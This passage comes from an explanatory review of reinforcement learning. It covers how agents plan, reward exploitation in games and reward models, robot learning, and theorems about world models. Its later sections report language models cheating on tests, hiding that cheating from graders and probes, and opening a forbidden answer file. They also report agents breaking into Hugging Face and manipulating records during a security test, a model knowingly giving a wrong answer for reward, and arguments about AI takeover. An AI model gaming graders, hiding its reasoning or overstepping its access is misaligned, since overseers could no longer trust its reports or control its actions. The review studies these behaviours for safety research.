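The agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that training had favoured this behaviour because each extra step gives the network more passes to complete its plan.

Several tests support the idea that moving in circles gives the agent time to plan. Plans were worse than usual when a circle began, with an F1 of 51 compared with 68 at similar moments in other games, and they improved about 60% faster during circles than at other times. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. Replacing a circle with the same number of waiting steps left the agent's later route unchanged for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. New agents that could do nothing for a smaller penalty replaced many of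 the circling steps with this action.

The probes linked the agent's odd behaviour to the state of its plan, and changing the waiting time then tested that link. Someone who only watched the agent might have concluded that it was confused.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went further in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and worked out how the network's weights build the plans. Each layer stores 32 memory values for every square, and a channel is a map of one of those values across the whole board. They found that many channels represent future moves. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will move right. Other channels do the same for the agent or for moves much later in the game.

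In a simplified example of how a plan grows, a box is on square 2 of a row and its target is on square 6, so the agent has to push the box right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first filters respond to the objects and activate the "right" channel at square 2, where the box is, and at square 5, next to the target. Other filters, called plan extension kernels, then spread this activity to neighbouring squares. One kind spreads it forwards from 2 to 3, and another spreads it backwards from 5 to 4. This completes the route in one pass, whereas spreading from the box alone would take three.

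Separate kernels carry activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets routes turn. These kernels are weaker than the ones that extend a route straight ahead, so the network turns mainly when it cannot continue straight. Walls produce negative values, and the same kernels spread these back along the route until the route fades and an alternative can replace it. Where two routes compete for the same box, each direction's channel suppresses the others, and the network keeps the stronger route.

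The team tested this account by deleting what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Deleting this from the 59 channels that hold routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Deleting it from the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%, while deleting it from 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced the share by 41.3%.

Changing the channels directly also worked better than using the earlier probes. For the agent's own movements, the success rate was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probe. According to the 2025 paper, the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, which is the same problem as with unit A. The agent's movement channels matter only when it is not pushing a box, which may explain why their success rate is still modest.

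The researchers also used this account to extend the agent's abilities. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards. When they multiplied the plan extension kernels by 1.4, longer routes became stable and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level.

### Whether this counts as search

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether to call this process search. Bush and colleagues do, because the network forms routes, appears to evaluate them and replaces bad ones. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search more strictly, as generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They looked for such values in the network and did not find them, though they had low confidence in this result.

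The 2025 paper, with several of the same researchers, treats activity in the route channels as a kind of value function. On that basis it claims to have found a real mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. The claim depends on a generous reading of "value", because a route's activity does not reflect its length, even though training penalises every step. Short routes usually win because their two ends meet sooner, and the team used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

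So the network's internal preference differs from the reward, and nobody could have learned this by reading the reward code. The difference is harmless here because the plans still lead boxes to targets. The Sokoban network is therefore a convincing example of learned planning, but not of planning towards the wrong goal.

The network's design probably helped it learn to plan, since its memory has the same layout as the board and its repeated passes suit a process that extends routes step by step. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without this kind of memory and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether agents in general learn to plan.

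### Look-ahead in Leela and a redirected maze agent

Leela Chess Zero is an open re-creation of AlphaZero that still competes at the highest level. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), reports that Leela's network, which is very different from the Sokoban networks, has learned to look ahead. This finding is narrower than those from Sokoban, because a network can represent a later move in a promising line without comparing several plans. Bush and colleagues note that the Leela study did not investigate a wider ability to plan.

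The intervention most relevant to the question of goals is in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), who redirected a maze agent by changing a few of its network's channels. The maze and the training stayed the same, so a fixed habit of moving up and right would not explain the change in route. The result suggests that part of the network's activity works like a marker for where to go. However, it shows only that the changed channels influence the agent's route. Other parts of the network may also influence it, and the agent does not necessarily plan its route as the Sokoban network does.

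### Attribution in *Understanding RL Vision*

Another method, attribution, starts from an observation instead of a concept and estimates how much each part of it contributed to an output. The results often appear as a heat map over the screen. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues applied attribution to an RL agent in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). Such a map could show, for instance, that a high value estimate depends on an enemy and not on the score display.

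Attribution suits agents that learn from pixels because researchers do not have to list the concepts first. But a person still has to interpret the bright patches on an attribution map. The AlphaZero preprint cites research in which maps from a trained and an untrained network looked the same. Schut and colleagues add that a map may help explain one move but makes it hard to identify a concept that applies across many positions. Maps are therefore useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers can test by changing the input or the network's activity.

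### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to find concepts without a list. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activity of the first as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then to reconstruct the original activity from them. Its training balances two aims:

loss = reconstruction error + β × total feature activity

A larger β leaves fewer features active. If the method works well, each feature represents one thing, whereas a single unit in the original network may respond to several.

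In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a small agent in the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sorts nine objects into four buckets, and a hidden rule determines which bucket accepts each shape. There are two possible rules, and no shape goes in the same bucket under both. A good strategy is to try a move that fits one rule and switch to the other if the game rejects it.

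The agent learned to do this, and some of the features matched parts of the strategy. One was active when the agent began by putting a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeded about half the time, as expected for a test of one of two equally likely rules. Another was active when the agent put squares in bucket 2 under the other rule, a move that always succeeded.

To measure the match, the team selected features that were right at least 80% of the time when active. For the four shapes, at least one selected feature was active in 78.5% of the decisions that involved the shape, compared with 100% for the four buckets. The bucket figure overstates the match, because a bucket counts as found if any of its features is active, and those features taken together were right only 51.3% of the time.

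The agent received a list of objects with their shapes and colours, and it trained on examples from a program before it learned from rewards. The results therefore provide little evidence about concepts learned from raw input. The autoencoder also had an extra training term that rewarded it for predicting the agent's actions, so its features could be expected to match actions. The autoencoder worked on saved activity, and the comparison of its features with concepts is a correlation, like the result of a probe. Testing whether the agent uses a feature would require changing that feature while the agent plays.

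### How much of a network these studies explain

The clearest figure for how much of a trained network is understood comes from the Sokoban work, in which Taufeeque and colleagues could label 75 of the network's 96 channels (78%) and found no clear pattern in the other 21. The percentage overstates their understanding, since a label such as "box moves left" does not cover everything a channel does, and they call their own account partial. The network has about 1.3 million weights and plays a game with very simple rules. There is no comparable percentage for AlphaZero, and most of the patterns found in its later layers are unexplained.

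The explained part of a network is also skewed toward concepts that researchers already had in mind, because a probe needs labelled examples of a concept somebody has defined. Bush and colleagues chose their two concepts because a Sokoban planner would find them useful, and they guessed well. Methods that need no labels reduce this problem but do not remove it, because researchers can describe only the features they recognise and mark the rest "no label". For example, researchers did not look for activity in KataGo that depends on rings of stones until an opponent had exposed the program's weakness in handling them.

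Schut and colleagues argue that most research of this kind covers only what people and machines both know. Their method goes beyond this, but its first filter removes any concept that is too hard for a weaker network to learn from examples.

In safety inspections, a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a concept, because the network may encode the concept in a way that a linear probe cannot read, or use a related concept that divides the world differently. Probes for a concept can also become less accurate as a network trains. In AlphaZero, probes for Stockfish's "threats" score improved during training and then got worse as the program grew stronger, even with a new probe trained at each stage. Anyone relying on that score to monitor the program would have understood its later, stronger versions less well.

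## Case reports from games, robots and language models

Reward exploitation means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Unlike goal misgeneralisation, it comes from a fault in the reward, or in the game or model that produces the reward. Much of the evidence on reward exploitation consists of single, well-documented cases. Such a case can prove that it happens but not how often, because measuring that would also require counting the training runs in which it didn't happen.

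### CoastRunners and Q*bert

In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the race, but its reward was the game's score, which players raise by hitting targets along the course rather than by completing it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there for as long as the game lasted. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but OpenAI reported that the agent scored about 20% more on average than human players. Infobae's *El lado oscuro del algoritmo* (2026) retells the case as a forerunner of the cheating that companies now find in language models.

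Someone who read the scoring rules carefully could have foreseen this, because finishing the race earns no points. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race, as it more or less does when people play.

The second case would have been much harder to foresee. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours, and moves on to the next round when all of them have changed. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play from pixels with an evolutionary method, which tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score better. One of the evolved players finished the first round and then hopped around, seemingly at random. The next round didn't start, but the cubes began to blink and the score climbed towards a million points. The expert in DeepMind's 2013 comparison had scored 18,900.

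The reward was again the score, while the designers wanted skill at clearing rounds. This time the two diverged because of a bug in the game itself, so reading the training code or the official rules would not have revealed the problem. Another player from the same project jumped off the pyramid to lure an enemy after it. The enemy's death earned enough points for an extra life, so the player could do this over and over.

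### Flaws in a learned simulator

An agent that practises inside a learned world model can exploit the model's mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) reported an early case in *World Models*. In their task, based on the shooting game Doom, monsters throw fireballs across a room and the reward is the number of time steps the player survives. The researchers used recordings of random play to train a model to predict the game, then trained an agent entirely inside that model, as Dreamer's designers later did.

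In an early experiment, the agent learned to move in a way that stopped the model's monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it fade. These movements have no such effect in the real game. The designers wanted the agent to survive in the game but rewarded it for surviving in the model, and the two differed because the model's predictions were wrong.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the model more random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance there is in its predictions.

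| Temperature | Average steps survived in the model | Average steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.0 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.3 | 732 | 753 |

When moved to the real game, the agent with the best result in the model did no better than an agent acting at random, which survived for 210 steps. The first row is an extreme case, because at such a low temperature the monsters hardly fired whatever the agent did. Higher temperatures made the model's flaws too unreliable to exploit, but at 1.3 the model was so difficult that the agent learned less from it. The researchers could identify the best setting only because they could test their agents in the real game.

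### Exploited reward models

The reward can also be a network's prediction of what people would prefer. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) blacked out the on-screen score and trained agents on nine games without it. The agents first imitated an expert's recorded games. An annotator then compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of the agent's play and picked the better clip in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learned to assign a reward to every screen so that the two clips' total rewards predicted the annotator's choice. The formula relating the totals to the choice was the one Brown and Young used for their agents' choices between objects.

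The agent then trained on the predicted rewards. In most runs the annotator was a program that picked whichever clip earned more points, so the researchers could check the predictions against the real score.

The method beat plain imitation in most games and exceeded human play in Pong and Enduro when it received new comparisons throughout training. The team then froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the real score collapsed, even though training should have been easier with a reward model that had already finished learning.

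A likely explanation is that the frozen model had learned from the screens the first agent reached. A new agent can reach other screens where the model's predictions are wrong, and nobody is correcting them anymore. When annotators kept making comparisons during training, they could mark down an exploit as soon as the agent used it regularly. Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation under these conditions, although the score sometimes dipped temporarily.

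Their remedy requires an annotator who can recognise an exploit in less than two seconds of play, which is fairly easy in Atari. But even there, human annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They meant this to help, but it created what the paper calls "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating useless moves. Human feedback led to clearly worse results than the program's feedback in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

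### Krakovna's collection

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public list of cases like these since 2018. It contains dozens of examples, many sent in by other researchers. They come from games and simulated robots, and from evolutionary methods as well as RL, so the problem is not limited to one algorithm.

The list can't be used to estimate how often exploits occur, because a case appears on it only if somebody noticed the behaviour, recognised it as an exploit and thought it worth reporting. It leaves out runs in which nothing odd happened, which makes exploitation look more common than it is, but it also leaves out exploits that nobody noticed, which has the opposite effect. Games are probably over-represented, since a boat going in circles is easy to spot and funny to watch. An exploit that made a warehouse robot's statistics look slightly better might never get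 reported.

The Atari experiment gives a better indication of how often exploitation occurs, because Ibarz and colleagues reported results for all nine of their games. Agents severely exploited a frozen reward model in three of the nine. This proportion comes from a small set of games, three of which the team chose because they are hard to explore, and from a set-up the team recommends against.

### Robots that learn from cameras

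Roboticists have had to supply more help than game researchers, even though robots would seem to be a better test of learning from raw input, since nobody designed the physical world for them.

In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2016) trained a single network to turn camera images into motor commands for tasks such as screwing a cap onto a bottle. During training, however, the robot had access to the exact positions of the objects. Simple controllers learned from reward to solve the task using these positions, and the network learned to reproduce the controllers' movements from the images alone.

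QT-Opt, which Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues presented in 2018, was closer to DQN. It is a version of Q-learning for robot arms, with a reward for lifting an object. Seven arms made about 580,000 grasp attempts over several months, and the final policy picked up unfamiliar objects in 96% of its attempts. Random arm movements would almost never have lifted anything, which is the same difficulty DQN had with the key in Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers solved this by collecting the first data with a hand-written routine that used some of what they knew about grasping.

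More recent systems need far less practice because people help throughout training. HIL-SERL, which appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2025, learned precise tasks, such as pushing a memory card into a circuit board, in 1 to 2.5 hours on a real robot. It started with a vision network pre-trained on ordinary photographs and a few demonstrations. People labelled images as success or failure to train the network that gave the reward. An operator also watched the robot practise and took over with a hand-held controller when it was going wrong. The result shows that RL can be practical on a real robot, but the system learned from much more than pixels and reward.

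In *Dream to Fly* (2025), Romero, Shenai and colleagues used DreamerV3 to train a racing drone, without human examples, to fly through a series of gates from raw camera images. Earlier systems had needed either a simplified picture of the gates or a long phase of imitation. Some had also needed an extra reward for keeping the next gate in view, which the new policy learned to do without one. A simulator made this possible, because a simulated drone can crash thousands of times without damage and the program always has its exact position, which it can use to calculate a reward for progress.

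### A robot that aligns crystals

One laboratory system shows particularly clearly how much else can be involved when a system is said to learn from images alone. Physicists who study a crystal often have to turn it until one of its axes of symmetry points along an X-ray beam. They use the pattern of spots that the crystal scatters onto a detector to guide them, which takes experience. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to do this task. The agent takes in an 84-by-84-pixel image and outputs two angles of at most ten degrees each. A robot arm turns the crystal by these angles, the instrument records a new pattern, and the cycle repeats.

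The reward at step t depends on d, the angle between the crystal and the nearest target orientation:

reward = 100 × (previous d − new d) / (starting d × √t)

If the crystal starts 40 degrees from the target and the first move brings it to 30, the reward is 100 × 10 / (40 × 1) = 25. The same ten degrees gained on the fourth move would earn only 12.5, so the agent earns more by turning the crystal the right way early. It gets another 100 for coming within five degrees of the target in 50 steps or fewer. The team found that this reward scheme worked faster and more reliably than a plain penalty for every step.

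In simulation, the agents reached the target almost every time. In 100 alignments on three real crystals, they needed only one or two more steps on average than in simulation. Without being shown how, the agents also learned to follow lines of high symmetry through the pattern towards the target, as human operators do.

Oppliger and colleagues describe the system as working "without access to crystallography and diffraction theory". This is true of the trained network, but its training relied on that theory. The agent practised only in a simulator that calculates the spots from the physics of diffraction, and the reward requires the crystal's true orientation, which only the simulator could supply. With real patterns, a conventional program finds the spots and redraws them as uniform dots, so the agent never receives the detector's raw image. A separate network, trained on labelled examples,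 decides when to stop.

The designers also varied the simulation by changing the distance to the detector and the spacing of the atoms, removing a quarter of the spots, shifting others and adding false ones. This technique, called domain randomisation, makes it likely that the real instrument will fall within the range the agent has practised on. It resembles the varied levels of Procgen, except that the designers chose each variation because they knew how real patterns differ from ideal ones.

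I would be unfair to call any of this cheating, since the aim was a useful instrument.

The knowledge of crystallography went into the simulator and the reward instead of the policy. This suits the laboratory well, but it makes the system weak evidence that an agent could learn such a task where no one has a theory good enough to simulate it.

### Limiting harm during exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and outside a game these can break things or hurt people. Safe exploration is the problem of learning without causing such harm.

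Simulation is the most common answer. The crystal agent made its 200,000 or more training moves without touching a real instrument. Training on the instrument would have been impractical, since each exposure takes at least a minute and 200,000 would take about 139 days. For the real set-up, Oppliger and colleagues also halved the range of angles in training, because the chamber is small and the arm has a limited reach. However, an agent trained in simulation has no reason to learn to avoid a danger that the simulator leaves out, such as a cable that can snag.

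When the practice has to happen on the real machine, a person can stand by and intervene, as HIL-SERL's operator did. *Trial without Error* (Saunders et al., 2018) tested this idea in Atari games. A person watched the agent for about four hours and blocked every action that would have led to a catastrophe. A second network, the blocker, learned to imitate these decisions and then took over. It prevented all the simple catastrophes, while an ordinary agent that only received penalties kept forgetting what it had learned about them and repeated its mistakes. The blocker reduced the number of more complex catastrophes but did not eliminate them, because it was itself a learned model and the agent could exploit situations it misjudged.

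### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Many researchers now use RL to train language models. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 2,000 publications and found that the field has split into work built on language models and work on specialised domains.

Among language models, the best-known attempt to leave out human guidance is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in January 2025. Developers had usually shown a model worked examples of good reasoning before they applied RL, but DeepSeek skipped this step. The model wrote out solutions to problems in mathematics and programming, and a program rewarded it if the final answer was correct and the text had the required format, regardless of how the model had reasoned.

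The method samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each one with the rest:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model produces four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely.

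During training, the model's accuracy on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions grew much longer, and it increasingly rechecked and corrected its own steps.

R1-Zero's success resembles AlphaZero's, but R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network pre-trained on trillions of words and word fragments, mostly written by people and including a great deal of mathematics, whereas AlphaZero started from random weights. R1-Zero needed this pre-training because of how the formula works. If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A network with random weights would produce gibberish and never a correct proof or program, so it would be stuck, as DQN was in Montezuma's Revenge. The pre-trained network already got about one competition problem in six right. *Understanding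 R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the base model sometimes checked its own work before any RL.

R1-Zero already had the concept of a prime number, or something with the same function, before it received its first reward. It is therefore not evidence that reward alone can produce concepts.

Reward also shapes the behaviour of language models, including behaviour the designers forgot about. R1-Zero often mixed Chinese and English in a single solution and was hard to read, because its reward depended only on the answer and the format. DeepSeek also chose a fixed program over a learned reward model for these tasks, because it expected a learned one to be open to exploitation at large scale. Ibarz and colleagues had run into that problem with their frozen reward models.

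Pre-training on human text changes what an exploit can look like. A language model's training text includes many accounts of exams, graders and people who get round them, whereas nothing suggests that the CoastRunners agent had any concept of cheating.

### Cheating in tests of language models

In 2026 several groups measured how often language models cheat, which is more informative than single cases. The UK's AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models and two from Anthropic. According to NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing*, all five attempted to cheat, and the OpenAI models did so more often. The models did not reliably report the cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. But the institute defined cheating broadly, to include anything from guessing an answer to attacking systems outside the task.

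The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, built a test called CheatBench, with tasks in ten categories. Each task is hard to solve, but the model can find a file containing the answer. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* reports that Grok 4.6 cheated most, in 81.5% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra least, in 48.2%. Cheating also varied widely by type of task. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of the game tasks but in all tasks involving complex reports or factual questions.

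These frequencies are real, but they come from situations designed to tempt the model, so we can infer little from them about ordinary use. Some of this behavior may also not have been cheating, because the instructions did not forbid the models to use the file. In one case, the model's own text shows that it was cheating. After seven failed attempts to design a protein, a version of Claude Opus found another agent's results. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, then opened the file a second later.

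Neither test shows that training caused the behaviour, since the models might have picked it up from human text. The company Goodfire tested this more directly. According to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, its researchers gave models mathematical puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open it. Ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers, taught the models to open the file almost every time.

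Goodfire then used a probe to detect activity associated with cheating and penalised the model for it during training. The company claims that this sharply reduces cheating, but so far it has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Training against a probe could also change how the network encodes cheating, so that the probe stops detecting it while the behaviour continues. The most important question for a larger test is whether that happens in large models.

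### Christiano's claim about high scores

In November 2026, Paul Christiano argued in a series of public lectures in Toronto that there is a high risk of AI systems taking control within three years. Christiano helped invent the method of training language models on human preferences and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, summarises the part of the argument about how training affects a model's goals as the claim that current methods produce models that "want high scores" and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them.

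According to Fakti's *Paul Christiano*, Christiano reasons that RL training moves a system step by step towards whatever the graders reward, which can produce one that looks for loopholes instead of doing what people intended. He adds that agents penalised for cheating sometimes learn to hide it better. This is plausible because graders penalise only the cheating they detect, so a model that hides it well gets as much reward as before.

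He also relies on the most serious incident of the year, in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. According to Christiano, as summarised in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), the agents manipulated records and attacked the platform to get a good grade. Wiblin adds in his summary that events unfolded almost as they would in an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. Those are large exceptions, and the disagreement is mostly about whether they would still hold for more capable models.

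An experiment at Anthropic supports the claim in part but also limits it. After the incident, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on many other graded tasks and broke the rules in a simulation of the Hugging Face test. But it was no worse than the normal model when no grading was involved. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, though Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

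This could mean that the model pursues scores wherever it finds them or, less worryingly, that it has learned habits that appear only when there are signs of grading. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two, much as the CoinRun results could not distinguish a goal from a habit of moving right. It does show that the damage was not general, at least in this model. By contrast, in earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues, a model trained to write insecure code began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

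Models sometimes give well-meant reasons for seeking a score. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training task whose official answer was wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 worked out the right answer, reasoned that honesty would get it less reward than the official answer, and in some cases deliberately gave the official answer to get the score, with an elaborate justification. If the stated reasons are the real ones, "wants high scores" is too simple a description. However, written reasoning is not a reliable guide to what drives a model's output, and the official answer is still wrong even if the model had good reasons for giving it.

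In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi accepts that taking over the grading can be a model's best option when a task is hard enough, but lists several ways this could end less badly than Christiano fears. A model might not seek more control once it has its reward, the risks might deter it, or people might notice in time. Christiano's estimates of the danger have also drawn criticism. Infobae notes that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and that he called these personal judgements. This is a fair objection to the estimates, but it doesn't affect the evidence on cheating.

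Christiano does not think the problem is hopeless. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports his view that fixing exploitable rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

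## Theorems about what competence implies

Training runs, tests and case reports are evidence about particular systems, whereas a theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has built yet. How much we can learn from it about a real agent depends on how closely the agent meets those assumptions.

### No free lunch and universal intelligence

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved several "no-free-lunch" theorems about learning and optimisation, some of them with William Macready. In the version for learning, if every possible problem counts equally, all methods, including random guessing, do equally well on average at predicting cases they have not observed.

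Suppose a machine has three switches, and each one either pays a coin or doesn't, so there are eight possible machines. A learner tries the first two switches and both pay. Two of the eight machines fit this result, and the third switch pays on only one of them. Whether the learner predicts a coin or no coin, it is right on one of the two machines, or half the time. The general proof uses the same idea. For every problem where a learner is right about an unobserved case, there is another problem with the same observations where it is wrong.

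A learner that succeeds must therefore have an inductive bias, and the bias must suit the problems it meets.

The theorem does not rule out broad competence, because real problems don't all count equally. With 100 switches there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible machines, and fewer than one in a thousand of them has a description at least 11 bits shorter than the full list of what each switch does. The theorem therefore averages almost entirely over machines with no pattern to learn. The world has a lot of structure, since objects persist and the same physical laws hold everywhere. A single learner that favours simple patterns could do well on an enormous range of structured problems and still do no better than chance on average over all possible problems. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a preference for simplicity as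 the usual way around such theorems.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built this preference into their 2007 definition of universal intelligence:

intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate. An environment with a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit program. With these weights, some agents do score higher than others, so "more generally intelligent" has a definite meaning.

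Nobody can calculate this score for a real agent, because no program can compute K in general and the list of environments is infinite. K also depends on the programming language, and it is an open question which languages are reasonable. The definition measures only the reward an agent gets, not what it knows.

### Paired goals and a hidden probability

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked whether an agent could be good at many different goals without learning how its environment works. They proved that it could not, under these assumptions:

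- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent observes them fully, and the probabilities of moving between them never change.
- Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent has at least two actions.
- The agent takes a goal as input, and it always makes the same move for the same goal and history. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
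- For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ (delta) is the agent's maximum failure rate.

A world model here means an estimate of every transition probability, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The proof gives a procedure for calculating these estimates from the agent's choices alone.

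Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and a researcher who doesn't know this wants to find out from an agent. The researcher gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can step left and then pull the lever 100 times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times, or it can step right and do the same, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. The agent's first step shows which way it has chosen.

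| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 98% | right |
| 69 | 45% | 55% | right |
| 70 | 54% | 46% | left |
| 80 | 99% | 1% | left |

The researcher raises k from 0 and records only the agent's first step each time, so the agent never has to pull the lever. A perfect agent switches from right to left at k = 70, so the researcher can infer a probability close to 0.7. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. If δ is 0.2, it must switch at 69, 70 or 71, because switching anywhere else would leave its chance of success too far below the best possible. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole world model.

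### The error bound and the role of depth

If p is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most:

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the depth of the goals. Each pull of the lever adds two subgoals (pulling it and getting the right outcome), and the first step adds one more, so 100 pulls give a depth of 201. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 0.05.

Greater depth can make up for poor performance. If δ is 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. The bound is then 0.14 at depth 201 but less than 0.05 at depth 2,001. An agent with even modest success at very long goals must therefore encode accurate probabilities.

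The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the error bound at depth 201 with δ = 0.2 is about 0.0011, which is 11 times the probability. An agent that meets these conditions could still behave as if the event never happened. This matters for safety because serious accidents are often rare events.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent is perfect at every goal it must reach with its next action, its choices put no limits on the probabilities. Suppose all of its actions have the same chance of opening a door. Any choice is then the best possible, whether that chance is 10% or 90%, so the choice reveals nothing about the chance. If the actions differ, the agent needs to know which is best, but not how good it is.

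The team also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of random play, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 for goals with a depth setting of 10 and 0.031 for a setting of 600. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, so the method seems to tolerate some weaknesses in the agents. However, these agents planned with a learned, explicit world model. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but it is not evidence that agents without such a component develop one.

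The first DQN differs greatly from the agent in the theorem because it had one fixed objective and no input for other goals. An agent that meets the theorem's assumptions would have to accept even unusual goals, such as opening a door at most 69 times in 100 attempts.

### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions. The agent may choose its actions partly at random, provided that δ is less than ½. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two goals always has at least half the best possible chance of success, but nothing can be learned from its choices. The error bound is somewhat larger than before but still shrinks as the goals get deeper.

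The agent also no longer has to observe the full state, even if every state looks the same to it. In the lever example, the agent could take its first step and then move at random, and eventually it would have pulled the lever 100 times. Only the first decision matters, and to make it the agent needs to compare the chances of the two outcomes. The agent could even achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had.

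Cifuentes points out that this result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes and every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. Both conditions are realistic, because a robot's camera doesn't show it everything and most tasks have a time limit.

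Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. With the 70% lever, the chance of three openings in a row is 34%, of one failure 30%, and of four openings in a row 24%. A perfect agent therefore prefers three openings to one failure, and one failure to four openings. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the chance of an opening is between 68% and 72%.

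### Changed environments and causal models

Another kind of generality is the ability to cope with changes to the environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved that this requires causal knowledge, meaning knowledge of what would happen if someone intervened.

Suppose low air pressure makes rain likely and also makes a barometer fall. In ordinary weather records, low barometer readings are correlated with rain, so an agent could forecast rain from the barometer alone. If somebody pushes the needle down by hand, an agent that still forecasts rain will do badly. An agent that forecasts well under every such change must act as though the pressure affects the rain and the barometer doesn't.

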